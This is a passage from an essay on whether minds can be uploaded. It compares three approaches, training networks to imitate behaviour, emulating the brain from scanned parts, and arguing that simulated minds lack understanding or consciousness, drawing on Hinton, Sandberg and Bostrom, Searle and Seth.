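Mitelut's central conjecture, which he calls path independence, is that behaviour and conscious experience depend on which brain activity occurs and not on what caused it. His evidence is that surgeons can produce emotions, visual images or an urge to act by passing a current through an awake patient's brain. In mice, experimenters can produce perceptions that lead to behaviour by using light to switch on neurons in the visual system.

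He also states the idea in the notation of probability. Suppose brain states S₁ and S₂ are together enough to produce a conscious state C, and that P₁ and P₂ normally cause them. Then

C ⊥ (P₁, P₂) | (S₁, S₂)

Once you know that S₁ and S₂ have occurred, knowing what caused them gives you no more information about C. An electrode could therefore replace P₁ and P₂.

This seems right, but it establishes less than Mitelut needs. The formula follows from the assumption that S₁ and S₂ are enough for C, and in all of his experiments S₁ and S₂ are states of living tissue. The experiments support the idea that a computer could drive a brain into a given state, but they do not show that a computer could have the experience without the brain. Mitelut thinks very accurate emulators would probably be conscious, although he says we do not know how detailed they would have to be. His training data cannot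 settle this, because E_c learns only to predict what an animal or person reports.

#### Is there enough data?

Mitelut compares the data he would need with the text that trains language models, which engineers count in tokens (words or pieces of words). He counts each sample from each recording channel as one token. Two years contain 63,072,000 seconds, so 15 rodents with 128 channels each, at 1,000 samples a second, would give

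15 × 128 × 1,000 × 63,072,000 ≈ 1.21 × 10¹⁴

That is about 121 trillion tokens, close to Mitelut's figure of roughly 100 trillion. He estimates that OpenAI trained its language model GPT-4 on a similar amount. A smaller experiment, with one rodent and 32 channels for 30 days, would give about 83 billion tokens.

This comparison is too generous. Brain activity usually changes little in a thousandth of a second, so most samples add less information than a new word does. The 121 trillion samples also come from 15 different brains. Each animal supplies about 8 trillion, and nobody could collect many more from the same animal, since two years is most of a mouse's life. Data from the other 14 can teach a network about rodents in general, as in Gwern's proposal, but not what one particular rodent has learned.

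### Knowledge that dies with its hardware

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, came to imitation because he wanted to build computers that use much less power.

A digital computer uses a lot of energy to keep every 0 distinct from every 1, which lets any two machines run the same program in exactly the same way. An analogue computer could save energy by using electrical currents to do arithmetic directly, much as a brain does. But manufacturing is imperfect, so no two analogue chips behave quite alike. As *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) explains, a network that learns on such a chip can compensate for the chip's peculiarities, and this ties what it learns to that chip.

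Suppose a component on one chip passes on only 80 per cent of the signal it should. To get a signal of strength 1, learning sets the connection to 1.25, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. On a second chip, the same component passes on 120 per cent. If an engineer copies the 1.25 across, the signal there has strength 1.5. Both chips can do the job, but they need different connection strengths.

Hinton calls this "mortal computation", because the knowledge is lost when the hardware dies. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, he says the way to pass it on is to train a younger computer to mimic the older one's outputs. He compares this method, called distillation, to education, "a slow and painful process". He estimates that people exchange a few bytes of information a second through language, whereas copies of a digital network can exchange gigabytes by averaging the changes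 to their connections.

If brains work like this, connection strengths read from a brain scan and loaded into a computer would be wrong unless the scan also captured every component's peculiarities. Imitation avoids this problem because the student learns its own connection strengths instead of copying the teacher's. A pseudonymous writer, the gears to ascension (2023), in *Hinton*, noticed that Hinton began a talk by denying that uploading was possible and then described how to do it by training a student on the brain's outputs, including its mistakes. The same writer suggested making an inexact structural copy first and then correcting it by distillation. The mouse plan also combines scanning with imitation, but it starts with imitation.

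A more radical reading of mortal computation would threaten the substrate claim. Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, distinguishes two possibilities. A mortal computation might be an ordinary one whose details nobody outside the system knows, in which case a digital computer could reproduce it if someone discovered them. Or it might be something that no Turing machine carries out. Kleiner argues that if consciousness is a computation, it is a mortal one and not a Turing computation.

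1. Every program consists of basic instructions, so any system that can carry out the program's computation can also carry out those instructions.
2. Some conscious animals cannot carry out such instructions, since nobody can program them.
3. If consciousness is a computation, those animals carry it out, so it cannot be a program.

The first step looks false. The odd-even switch cannot run a laptop's instructions, but a programmer can make a laptop go through the same two states in the same order. Kleiner could reply that the laptop and the switch are then performing different computations, but then his conclusion would not rule out a laptop reproducing everything the switch does. He also accepts that an ordinary computer might somehow realise a mortal computation.

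### A jewel that learns to be someone

Greg Egan's science-fiction story *Learning to Be Me* (1995; first published in 1990) describes imitation training that lasts for decades. From childhood, everyone has a small computer in their skull, the "jewel", which receives the same sensory signals as the brain. A second device, the "teacher", compares the jewel's thoughts with the brain's and makes a small correction to the jewel whenever they differ. The teacher monitors only certain critical neurons, because monitoring all of them would be impractical.

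In their early thirties, most people "switch". Surgeons connect the body to the jewel and turn the teacher off. For a week they compare the jewel's signals with the brain's, and then they destroy the brain. Nobody needs a theory of how the brain works. The narrator learns in an engineering course that feedback can make a flexible enough neural network mimic almost any system without explaining it.

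The narrator puts off the operation for years. Two months before it is due, his body stops obeying him and orders pineapples when he wants apples. He eventually realises that he is the jewel and that his teacher has broken down. He had never controlled the body, and his choices had matched its movements only because the teacher kept correcting him. After the operation he does control it, and he cannot guess what the brain would have done. The surgeons must see the mismatch, but nobody intervenes. He concludes that the hospital deleted the evidence and destroyed the brain, the only witness.

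The story illustrates a problem with testing a copy while correcting it. Twenty-eight years of agreement under constant correction did not show that the jewel would agree with the brain when left alone. Small differences can grow, because a different response leads to a different situation, which calls for another response. The mouse plan would have the same problem if researchers tested the twin only while using the film to keep it on course. They would have to let it run freely and then give it new tasks.

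*research direction be the agi you want to see in the world* proposes a real device rather like the jewel, with electrodes placed in a human brain and a network trained to predict the brain's activity and write activity back into it. The proposal presents this as a possible route to gradual uploading, but describes the idea as highly speculative and notes that its authors are not neuroscientists.

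### What the view takes for granted

The proposals differ in what they record and in whom they would copy.

| Proposal | What it records | What the network has to match | Whom it copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannell's mouse plan | Film and sensor data from a whole life, plus brain scans | The mouse's movements | One mouse |
| Gwern's middle way | Brain activity and eye movements of many people | Correct answers and brain activity | Nobody in particular |
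| Mitelut's emulators | Brain activity and behaviour together | Both | The recorded animals |
| Egan's jewel | Sensory signals and selected neurons | The brain's thoughts, with constant correction | One person |

All of them assume that a record of practical size contains enough information. We can roughly check this for a person using Hinton's figure of a few bytes a second. Someone who talked day and night for 80 years at five bytes a second would produce about 13 gigabytes, or 100 billion bits. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections, so the record would contain one bit for every thousand connections, far too little to determine the strength of each. But the copy may not need every strength. Gwern thinks the information in a brain amounts to gigabytes, which a lifetime's speech could just about hold if little of the speech were repetition. Film and brain recordings would add more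 information. So the view requires that most of the detail in the connections is either irrelevant or the same in everyone.

Proponents disagree about how much architecture, the layout of the network before training, matters. Mitelut says it does not matter as long as the network is expressive enough and has enough data, citing a theorem about what networks can approximate. Cannell says a suitable layout is the key to training efficiently, and he would take hints from neuroscience. These positions are compatible in principle, because a bad layout might succeed with unlimited data. Cannell's position is more relevant when the data come from one animal's life, and it lends some support to critics such as Steven Byrnes, who doubts that anyone can upload a brain without understanding how it works.

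The view also requires that the recorded outputs reveal whatever is worth copying. A memory that never affects what a person says or does leaves no trace in a behavioural record, though a brain recording might capture it. The ability to learn is even harder to copy from a recording, because a faithful copy of a mouse has to change with experience as the mouse would, and a recording shows the mouse learning each thing for the first time only once.

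## The view that the mechanism must be copied or understood

Many people who expect a mind to run on a computer one day doubt that imitation alone will be enough to achieve this. Some would copy the brain part by part, without asking what each part is for. Others think such a copy will not work until neuroscientists have worked out the brain's algorithms.

### Building from the parts up

The standard text on copying the mechanism is *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), which came out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford. It proposes scanning one particular brain in detail and building a software model faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way. Engineers would need a complete list of the brain's parts, including every neuron and every synapse (a junction where one neuron signals to another), and rules for how each part changes from moment to moment, which they would then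 run. They would need to understand enough to know which data to collect, but not how the parts produce intelligence. For instance, if thinking depends on rhythms in the brain, a correct model of the neurons will produce those rhythms even if nobody knows what they do.

Sandberg and Bostrom also put the difference between simulation and emulation into symbols. Let x be the state of a system, I its input and O its output:

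x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))

O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system simulates the first if, given the same inputs, its outputs stay within some tolerance of the first's. It emulates the first if its states also change by the same rule f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling. So the four-state counter simulates the two-state switch but does not emulate it.

No copy of a brain could meet this standard for long, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, which makes tiny initial differences grow. Sandberg and Bostrom, like Turing, therefore suggest a looser standard, under which the copy's errors only have to be smaller than the brain's own noise.

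Whole brain emulation depends on scale separation, meaning that below some level the details stop mattering. Computers have such a level, so a Commodore 64 emulator can ignore the voltages in the original machine's chips. A turbulent fluid has no such level, because small eddies affect large ones, and predicting the large ones requires simulating the small ones. If brains are like turbulence in this respect, whole brain emulation is infeasible. Small causes in a brain do sometimes have large effects. For example, stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it senses.

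Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven possible levels of detail for emulating a brain, and in an informal poll, most people at the workshop expected the right one to be between the fourth and the sixth. A model at the fourth level tracks when each neuron fires and the state of its synapses. The fifth adds voltages and the channels that let charged atoms through the cell's membrane, and the sixth adds the concentrations of chemicals. Because the poll was informal, it is weak evidence about which level is right.

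*Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, a dialogue about a later scanning plan, includes an argument that a scan must capture membranes, synapses and the proteins in them, but can leave out the machinery that switches genes on and off. The argument is based on reaction speed. People react quickly, so single neurons must respond faster still. In so short a time, chemicals can drift only across the tiny gap at a synapse, so any other signal must be electrical, and voltages exist only across membranes. A commenter replied that most of what we care about takes more than five minutes of thought, and that slower changes may matter over that time. The reply seems right, because reaction speed shows only which processes quick reactions don't need, and longer thought, such as planning a holiday, may still depend on them.

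### Why a brain might be easier to copy than the weather

In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Horgan asked the economist Robin Hanson how engineers could emulate brains that scientists cannot explain. Hanson answered that they need only understand how each type of brain cell processes signals. He compared this to writing an emulator for an old computer. The emulator will run the old software even if nobody knows how that software works.

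The writer Timothy Lee objected that a computer can be emulated only because people designed it, and its specification defines which details matter. Neurons have no specification, so he argued that any model of them will leave out something that affects the result, and that the errors will grow as they do in a weather forecast.

Hanson replies in *Signal Mappers Decouple* that evolution shaped brains to process signals, whereas nothing shaped the weather to do anything. A device can process signals reliably only if it shields them from the many other physical events in its material, so we should expect only a tiny fraction of a brain's variables to matter. Hanson cites the 200,000 people who had artificial ears, which do not simulate the tissue they replace, and notes that people can still do most jobs after a knock on the head or a moderate dose of a drug.

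This is a good reason to think that only a few variables matter, but it doesn't show which ones. With the ear, engineers already knew what the replacement had to do. Hanson also sets a low standard, because he wants emulations that can replace human workers and says the equivalent of a brain on mild drugs would be good enough. Someone who hoped to survive as an upload might want a higher standard.

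### How far the work has got

Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90 per cent of the neurons. Nobody has yet recorded that share of any animal's neurons at once while telling each neuron apart. Their survey shows that in the fruit fly, wiring maps are well ahead of activity recordings, while in mammals both are at an early stage.

| Animal | Largest recordings of single neurons | Wiring mapped at the level of synapses |
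|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | About half of the nervous system | Complete, in about ten animals |
| Fruit fly | Tens of thousands of neurons | Complete |
| Zebrafish larva | About 80 per cent of the brain | Whole brain imaged, checking under way |
| Mouse | About a million neurons, or 1 per cent | One cubic millimetre, or 0.2 per cent |
| Human | Very small areas, in patients | About one cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully checked |

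The recordings last for minutes or hours, and the methods that cover the most neurons are usually too slow to catch each electrical pulse.

The price of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to roughly $100 for recent zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion to map. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of the survey, uses a budget of $100 billion for a human connectome (a map of all the neurons and their connections), or about $1.16 a neuron. Its chart shows the price falling towards $1 by 2030. That is optimistic for human neurons, whose size and many branches make tracing errors harder to fix.

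Computing power is a smaller obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple model of a mouse brain needs one or two terabytes of memory. A leading chip in 2025 held 288 gigabytes, so four to seven could store the model, although they would also have to exchange data fast enough. The scan data would take up much more space, about a million terabytes for a mouse and more than two thousand times as much for a human.

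The field mostly lacks data that link wiring to activity in the same animal. A connectome shows which neurons connect, but usually not which molecules they use or how strongly they respond. Randal Koene (2025), in *From Structure to Self*, calls the step from such a map to a working model the "functionalization problem". Progress is fastest in small animals. Models built from the fly's connectome have predicted how its neurons respond during feeding and grooming. However, the Carboncopies Foundation, which Koene belongs to, denied that a much-discussed demonstration in 2026 amounted to uploading a fly. According to the summary, emulating an animal with fewer than a million neurons would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and could happen within the decade.

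### Byrnes's case for understanding the brain first

Steven Byrnes (2023), in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, agrees with Hanson that the first step is to map a human connectome, but disagrees about the second step. The code for Hanson's kind of emulation would be a very long list of numbered neurons with their properties and connections. Byrnes expects a successful upload to look more like an unusually complicated machine-learning program, with readable learning algorithms and variables that have names like "prediction error". The scan would supply the huge tables of numbers that hold one person's memories and desires. Byrnes would prefer to be wrong, because an upload that nobody understood would be hard to modify into something dangerous.

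While a mother suckles her young, certain neurons deep in her brain fire together every few minutes. Each burst sends a pulse of the hormone oxytocin into her blood, which makes the milk flow. Researchers took decades to explain how these neurons synchronize their firing, because neither synapses nor electrical junctions link them. A 2008 model finally reproduced the pulses. In it, the cells release oxytocin and other chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals, and the chemicals spread through the surrounding tissue.

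Someone who built these cells from a wiring diagram would leave out the link between them. Yet the cells' behaviour is easy to describe, because they release a pulse of hormone every few minutes during suckling. A network could learn that rule from a record of suckling and hormone levels. The example therefore favours imitation over bottom-up modelling, but only if somebody measures the hormone, which the cameras in the lo-fi mouse plan would not do.

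An animal that eats something new and feels sick a few hours later will avoid that food afterwards, but not if the sickness comes within minutes or after several days. Byrnes cites a 2015 study that traced the delay to two chemical processes in neurons of the insular cortex. Both begin 15 to 30 minutes after the new taste. One ends after about three hours and the other after about eight. A researcher who assumed that a neuron's response depends only on the last few seconds would see the same input produce different responses for no apparent reason.

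An imitating network has a similar problem if its memory is too short. Eight hours of film at 30 frames a second is 864,000 frames, and the network would have to retain the fact that the mouse tried a new food near the start. Engineers can give the network a longer memory, but it also needs examples. Film of a mouse that never fell sick after a meal doesn't show how it would have reacted, and film of one that fell sick once shows the effect of only one length of delay between eating and sickness. Recordings of many mice could teach the network the general rule.

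A typical synapse joins two neurons. In the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, some synapses join three, and one of the three neurons sends its output from a dendrite. Byrnes suspects the brain contains many other such oddities. If so, modelling every kind of part may be as much work as understanding every circuit. He thinks there are at most a few thousand kinds of circuit to understand, since the human genome has only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which must also build the rest of the body.

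This hardly affects imitation, because a student network does not need synapses to reproduce what a mouse does. It would matter if a copy had to match the brain's mechanism to have a mind.

Byrnes also worries, more generally, that people who do not know what a circuit is for cannot tell when their model of it is wrong. He quotes a book, *The Idea of the Brain*, on the thirty or so neurons that control a lobster's stomach. According to the book, researchers have the full wiring diagram and know what the neurons do, but after decades of modelling still cannot fully explain how the neurons do it. Byrnes says he has not checked the passage, and Sandberg and Bostrom had earlier named the same circuit as one of the few that modellers had captured in something like its real complexity. The worry largely does not apply to imitation, because each step of training compares what the network does with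 what the animal did. But this comparison can be made only for situations that somebody recorded.

### Mandelbaum's dilemma

In *Everything and More*, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum says a copy of someone's connectome probably would not have that person's psychology, because a connectome leaves out serotonin, dopamine and the many other chemicals that change how neurons behave. These neuromodulators can make a steadily firing neuron fire in bursts, or silence a whole circuit. They act on every neuron and synapse in the roundworm. Drugs can make a person calm, excited or sleepy, probably without changing the wiring, so two brains with the same connectome can be in quite different mental states.

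Mandelbaum concludes that supporters of emulation face a dilemma. They can accept that consciousness depends on our particular biology, in which case a silicon copy will not be conscious. Or they can remain functionalists and say that things smaller than neurons fill the roles that matter. Then a copy might be conscious, but making it would take far more data, and emulation would lose its main attraction, that it seemed achievable without understanding the brain.

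The second option is less damaging than he suggests. Sandberg and Bostrom never said that wiring was enough, and their fifth and sixth levels already include neuromodulation and chemical concentrations. Each extra level requires more resources, but these two are still far less detailed than a molecule-by-molecule copy of a brain.

Hanson and Mandelbaum draw opposite conclusions from the effects of drugs. Hanson argues that the brain tolerates chemical disturbance, since a person can still work after taking a drug. Mandelbaum takes the change in mood as evidence that chemistry is part of the mind. Both can be right, because Hanson wants the copy to do a job and Mandelbaum wants it to have a personality.

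Mandelbaum also argues that uploads without feelings might do nothing. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so a copy that felt nothing might have no desires, and on many theories a creature without desires has no beliefs either. The argument is less convincing for a copy trained on behaviour. If the original mouse searches for food when hungry, an accurate copy must do so too, so the argument could show at most that the copy searches without wanting anything.

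### How to judge a copy

Sandberg and Bostrom rank several kinds of success in brain emulation. A "functional brain emulation" shows brain-like activity, such as the patterns of sleep and waking. An "individual brain emulation" resembles one particular brain more than any other and keeps most of its memories and skills. At higher levels, the copy can take over a person's social role, has the same kind of experiences, or counts as the same person. A network trained only on behaviour might take over the social role, and even fool the person's friends, without showing any brain-like activity.

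Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, want to test activity and behaviour together. They compare two weather forecasts, one based on statistics from previous days and the other on a simulation of air currents. Both may be right about tomorrow, but Linssen and Koene expect the simulation to do better in conditions it was not fitted to.

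Tests of activity would compare how often neurons fire, how the gaps between pulses vary, which neurons fire together and how the network responds to a stimulus. These tests can expose faults in the software, such as time steps so long that simulated neurons fire together when real ones would not.

To test behaviour, Linssen and Koene would use standard psychological tests. In one, a person watches a series of letters and responds when the current letter matches the one a set number of steps earlier. In another, the person names the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Other questions would cover the person's own memories. The copy should match the original's results rather than score well, so a copy of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia too. They call this match "fidelity". They would test the copy soon after the upload, before its new life changes it.

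They admit that no agreed set of tests exists, that nobody knows what score is good enough, and that passing every test would still not prove that a copy was faithful. Mapping a brain at the level of synapses also destroys it, so researchers would have to test the original beforehand. They can record only a tiny part of a living human brain neuron by neuron, so for a person, most of the comparison would have to rest on behaviour.

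### The reply on cost

Jacob Cannell accepts much of Byrnes's argument that bottom-up modelling is difficult, and sees this as another reason to prefer the easier route of imitation. A participant in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* estimated the cost of scanning a human brain with a method that expands the tissue elevenfold in each direction, so that its fine structure is visible under a microscope.

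1. A human brain and spinal cord fill about 1,400 cubic centimetres, which would swell to about 1.9 cubic metres.
2. One microscope covers about 10⁻¹⁴ cubic metres a second, so the job takes 1.9 × 10¹⁴ microscope-seconds.
3. Ten years is about 3 × 10⁸ seconds, so the project needs roughly 600,000 microscopes.
4. At $200,000 each, they cost about $120 billion.

X-rays from particle accelerators might bring this cost down to $3 billion. But X-rays show the shapes of cells and few of their molecules, so the cheaper method works only if researchers can infer from a neuron's shape which receptor proteins it has, and nobody knows whether they can.

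The lo-fi mouse project seems cheap by comparison, at an estimated $10 million, though a mouse is a much smaller target. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* uses a budget of $1 billion for a mouse connectome, a hundred times as much. But Cannell's plan also includes brain scans of several mice, and unless those scans are much coarser than a full connectome, most of the saving disappears.

Cheaper data may also be less informative. The people in the dialogue considered training a large network to predict brain activity, but worried that it would match the recordings and still go wrong in new situations. One of them argued that a good enough scan captures what produces the activity, so researchers could calculate the brain's response to a new situation instead of extrapolating from old ones. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that many different models often fit the same passive recordings, and recommend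 switching chosen neurons on or off to see what changes. An imitation project could do this too, and train the virtual mouse on the results, but it would need surgery and laboratory equipment as well as cameras.

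## The view that a simulated mind is not a mind

Even if engineers wrote a program that matched one person's brain neuron by neuron, some philosophers and neuroscientists would deny that it had a mind. Some think it would understand nothing, and others think it would feel nothing. Better scans and more training data would not change their view, because they reject the claim that running the right program is enough to produce a mind.

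### The Chinese Room

In the 1970s, Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate it, a program with a stored outline of what usually happens in restaurants could answer no, even though the answer isn't in the story. Some researchers held that such a program literally understood the story. John Searle tried to refute them in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980).

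Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself alone in a locked room. People outside pass in three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for choosing which Chinese symbols to pass back. The rules identify symbols only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the batches are an outline of what usually happens in a restaurant, a story and some questions, or that the symbols he passes back are answers. The rules are so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

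1. If running a certain program were enough for understanding Chinese, anyone who ran it would understand Chinese.
2. In the room, Searle runs the program.
3. He does not understand a word of Chinese.
4. So running the program is not enough, and a computer that runs it understands no more than he does.

Searle's argument goes beyond the point that two different mechanisms can give the same answers. He let his opponents choose any program they liked, including one with the same inner steps as a Chinese speaker's mind, because a person could follow those steps too without understanding anything. The argument therefore applies to functionalists as well as behaviourists.

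Searle argued that a program responds only to the shapes of symbols, whereas a belief is about something, a property philosophers call "intentionality". A computer may print "4" when someone types "2 plus 2", but it doesn't understand that "4" means four. The people who use it supply the meaning. Since brains do produce understanding, Searle concluded that they do it through causal powers other than those of running a program, and that any machine that understands must have equivalent powers.

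#### The whole system

Researchers at Berkeley replied that Searle was only one part of a system that also included the rules, the paper and the stored symbols, and that the system might understand Chinese even if he didn't. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, he argued, and he would still not understand Chinese.

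That doesn't follow, because something inside Searle might have an ability that he lacks. A laptop can emulate a Commodore 64, and the emulated machine can run games that the laptop's operating system cannot open. Similarly, Searle might carry out a process that understands Chinese even though he doesn't. He objected that the only reason to believe in this second mind is that the answers are good. He added that a stomach also turns inputs into outputs in a way that a program could describe, and nobody thinks stomachs understand anything. A functionalist can reply that a stomach isn't organised like a Chinese speaker's mind. Still, Searle was right that his critics had shown only that the system might understand Chinese.

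#### A robot body

Researchers at Yale suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that its symbols would have causal connections to real hamburgers. Searle noted that they were conceding that handling symbols is not enough for understanding. He then imagined doing the computer's job inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera, and some that he sends out move the legs, but he does not know this and understands no more than before.

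This answer has the same weakness as his answer about the whole system, because it infers what the robot lacks from what the man inside it lacks. The robot reply should still worry anyone who plans to keep an upload in a virtual world. If understanding requires causal contact with real things, the virtual mouse in Cannell's plan would understand less than the robot, because the mouse would live in a simulated laboratory.

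#### A simulated brain

A third reply, the closest to whole brain emulation, is that a program simulating every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain would understand whatever the speaker understands. Searle answered by imagining a man operating an enormous set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The man looks up which valves to turn, and eventually Chinese answers come out. Searle thought it was absurd that the man and the pipes together could understand Chinese. He said the pipes copy the pattern of the firings, but not the brain's power to produce mental states.

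The absurdity is less obvious at the brain's scale. A man who turned one valve a second would need more than three million years to turn one for each of the brain's 100 trillion connections. Nobody can picture such a system well enough to see that it understands nothing. The two sides disagree precisely about whether the pattern alone can produce mental states.

Searle accepted that if a robot had a simulated brain and behaved just like a person, we could not help believing that it had a mind. But he thought we should give up that belief once we learned that a program explained its behaviour. By this standard, convincing its family would not show that an upload had a mind.

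Searle thought that things other than human brains might be able to understand. People might one day build a thinking machine out of artificial neurons, and Martians might think with brains made of something else. In his view, only experiment could show which materials would work, just as only experiment could show whether photosynthesis could happen without chlorophyll.

### A simulated storm and a simulated calculator

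Searle also pointed out that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave us drenched, or a simulated fire to burn down the neighbourhood. He asked why anyone would then expect a simulation of understanding to understand.

David Reichert, in *Simulated rainstorms don't make for an argument* (2026), finds two possible arguments in the rainstorm analogy. One is that simulated consciousness is not consciousness. If "simulated" means "fake", this is true by definition, but no functionalist thinks that fake consciousness is real. The other is that a simulated brain is not a brain and therefore cannot be conscious. This assumes that consciousness depends on something a simulated brain leaves out. The analogy is a good reminder that a simulation does not automatically have the properties of the thing it simulates, but it does not show which properties are missing.

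Some simulations produce the real thing. Reichert borrows an example from his colleague Shamil Chandaria, in which a computer simulates the circuits of a pocket calculator. The simulated calculator has no plastic case or wires, but if you enter 17 × 3, it really calculates the answer, 51.

For some things, whether a simulation counts as the real thing depends on what it is connected to. A simulated thermostat in a simulated house does not heat anything. If an engineer connects the same program to a real thermometer and boiler, it controls the temperature of a real house, so it is a thermostat. No such connection would make a simulated stomach a real one, because digestion means breaking down actual food.

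A simulation can be a real instance of something if a pattern of inputs, inner steps and outputs is enough to make it that thing, but not if a particular material or physical effect is required. Many mental abilities seem to require only the pattern, as calculation and temperature control do. An upload that worked out a route and steered a robot along it would really have found its way. Conscious experience is harder to classify because there is no agreed account of what it consists in. Functionalists think it is like calculation, while their opponents think it is more like digestion, which requires particular chemical effects. The fact that a simulated storm makes nothing wet is not evidence for either view.

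A common reply is that simulated rain would feel wet to a simulated person. But this assumes that a simulated person can feel anything, which is the point in dispute.

### Anil Seth's biological naturalism

Searle called his own position "biological naturalism". The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), uses the name for the view that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He thinks intelligence is mostly a matter of what a system does, so he accepts that a sufficiently accurate simulation of intelligent behaviour may be intelligent. But a simulation of the processes behind consciousness is guaranteed to be conscious only if computation is enough for consciousness, which he doubts.

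#### Does a brain have software?

Seth argues that brains, unlike computers, do not separate software from hardware. Learning alters the brain's wiring, and the chemistry that keeps its cells alive alters its activity. He cites research suggesting that neurons sometimes fire to prevent a build-up of damaging chemicals. If so, the same electrical pulse can both signal to other neurons and protect the cell that produces it.

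Whole brain emulation depends on scale separation, and researchers can measure how much of it a system has. A high-level description is "closed" if knowing the finer details would not improve its predictions. For the four-state counter, "odd or even" is a closed description and "lower half or upper half" is not. Seth suspects that evolved brains may partly or wholly lack closed descriptions, but he treats this as something to measure.

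An experiment with silicon supports his suspicion about evolution. Adrian Thompson used a process modelled on natural selection to design circuits on reconfigurable chips. Some of the successful circuits relied on how far their parts were from the chip's power supply. Others worked only at certain room temperatures, so he tried evolving circuits in fridges set to different temperatures. Both kinds of circuit depended on physical details that a normal wiring diagram would omit. But nobody would conclude that these chips were conscious. Mixing software with hardware makes a system harder to copy, but connecting that mixture with experience takes a further argument.

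A programmer could add a variable for the damaging chemicals, as with nitric oxide. Seth replies that some of what matters may not be computation. Only the order of the steps matters in a Turing machine, but a brain may also depend on exact timing and on electrical fields that vary continuously. A digital computer can approximate timing and fields, and Seth leaves open whether an approximation could be conscious. He also appeals to Hinton's idea of mortal computation.

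#### From perception to metabolism

Seth's positive case starts with perception and works down to the chemistry of cells.

1. The brain perceives by guessing. It predicts the signals that will arrive from the senses, compares them with the signals that do arrive, and corrects its guess. What we experience is the brain's best guess about the world.
2. The brain also predicts signals from inside the body, such as blood pressure, mainly in order to control them. Seth thinks that emotions feel good or bad because they are bound up with this control.
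3. The purpose of the control is to stay alive, and the work of staying alive goes on inside every cell. A living cell constantly rebuilds its own parts and the membrane around them. Biologists call this autopoiesis, or self-production. A car factory produces cars, but it does not produce itself.
4. A single principle may cover all of this, from perception down to metabolism.

This is the free energy principle. To stay alive, an organism has to remain within a narrow range of states, so it must avoid signals that would be very improbable for a living thing of its kind. Let p(s) be the probability of a signal s according to the organism's model of the world. The surprise of that signal is −ln p(s), which is about 0.7 for a signal with a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one with a probability of one in a hundred. An organism cannot easily calculate this directly, but it can reduce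 a related quantity:

F = −ln p(s) + D

D measures how far the organism's current guess about the causes of the signal is from the best possible guess. Since D is never negative, F, the variational free energy, is never smaller than the surprise, so keeping F low keeps surprise low. Under some simplifying assumptions, reducing F amounts to reducing prediction errors.

Metabolism involves free energy in another sense, the energy available to do work. Seth suggests that the two kinds of minimisation may physically be the same process, though he acknowledges that people dispute what this means. One link between them is a law of physics that says erasing a bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. But the law also applies to laptops, so it doesn't set living things apart.

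The biochemist Nick Lane has a more specific proposal, which Seth also discusses. Mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, generate strong electrical fields. Lane thinks these fields help produce conscious states and that anaesthetics work by disrupting them.

Seth adds that every system we know to be conscious is alive, which he thinks makes his view no more speculative than its rival. But they all also have nervous systems and evolved on Earth, so the observation does not show that consciousness depends on life. He admits that his case may be entirely wrong.

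### Commentaries on Seth

Peter Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, agrees that biology matters to consciousness but thinks Seth is wrong to base that claim on prediction. A male funnel-web spider can live safely in his den for years, ambushing prey, but no female will come to him, so he has to go out into an unpredictable world to mate. If his actions served to reduce surprise, he would stay in the den, yet natural selection favours the males who leave. Corals release their eggs and sperm into the sea and never find out whether the timing was right, so good timing cannot make their later sensations more predictable.

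In an earlier book, Seth answered a similar objection by saying that living things must let some things change so that others can stay the same. Godfrey-Smith responds that reproduction is not a way of keeping anything the same, and that the spider's body is fine as long as he stays at home. This is a serious objection to the claim that all behaviour serves prediction, which the fourth step of Seth's argument depends on. It is a weaker objection to the idea that perception works by prediction, which Godfrey-Smith thinks may be true of many animals.

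Johannes Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, points out that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to life. Engineers already build AI systems that work by prediction, chips that run in continuous time, and robots with bodies. Biological naturalists must therefore either stick to these properties and accept that some machines will soon have them, or keep switching to properties that machines still lack.

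Kleiner's solution starts from Putnam's definition of pain, which uses a table with probabilities, but allows any mathematical description in place of the table. He defines biological naturalism as the view that no such description, however complicated, captures what it takes to feel pain. This avoids the dilemma but has serious drawbacks. The view as he defines it doesn't mention life, and if it were true, no mathematical theory could identify which systems are conscious. Kleiner thinks it would rule out consciousness in artificial systems because people need a formal description to build them. That reasoning seems to fail for an organism that somebody grew from cells without fully understanding it.

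In his article, Seth already accepts the first half of Kleiner's dilemma. He allows that life need not be based on carbon and that a machine alive in the relevant sense might be conscious. He also says that if metabolism and self-production turn out to be functions at a finer level of detail, then "so be it", because life would still matter. His view is therefore close to a functionalism that describes mental states at the level of molecules.

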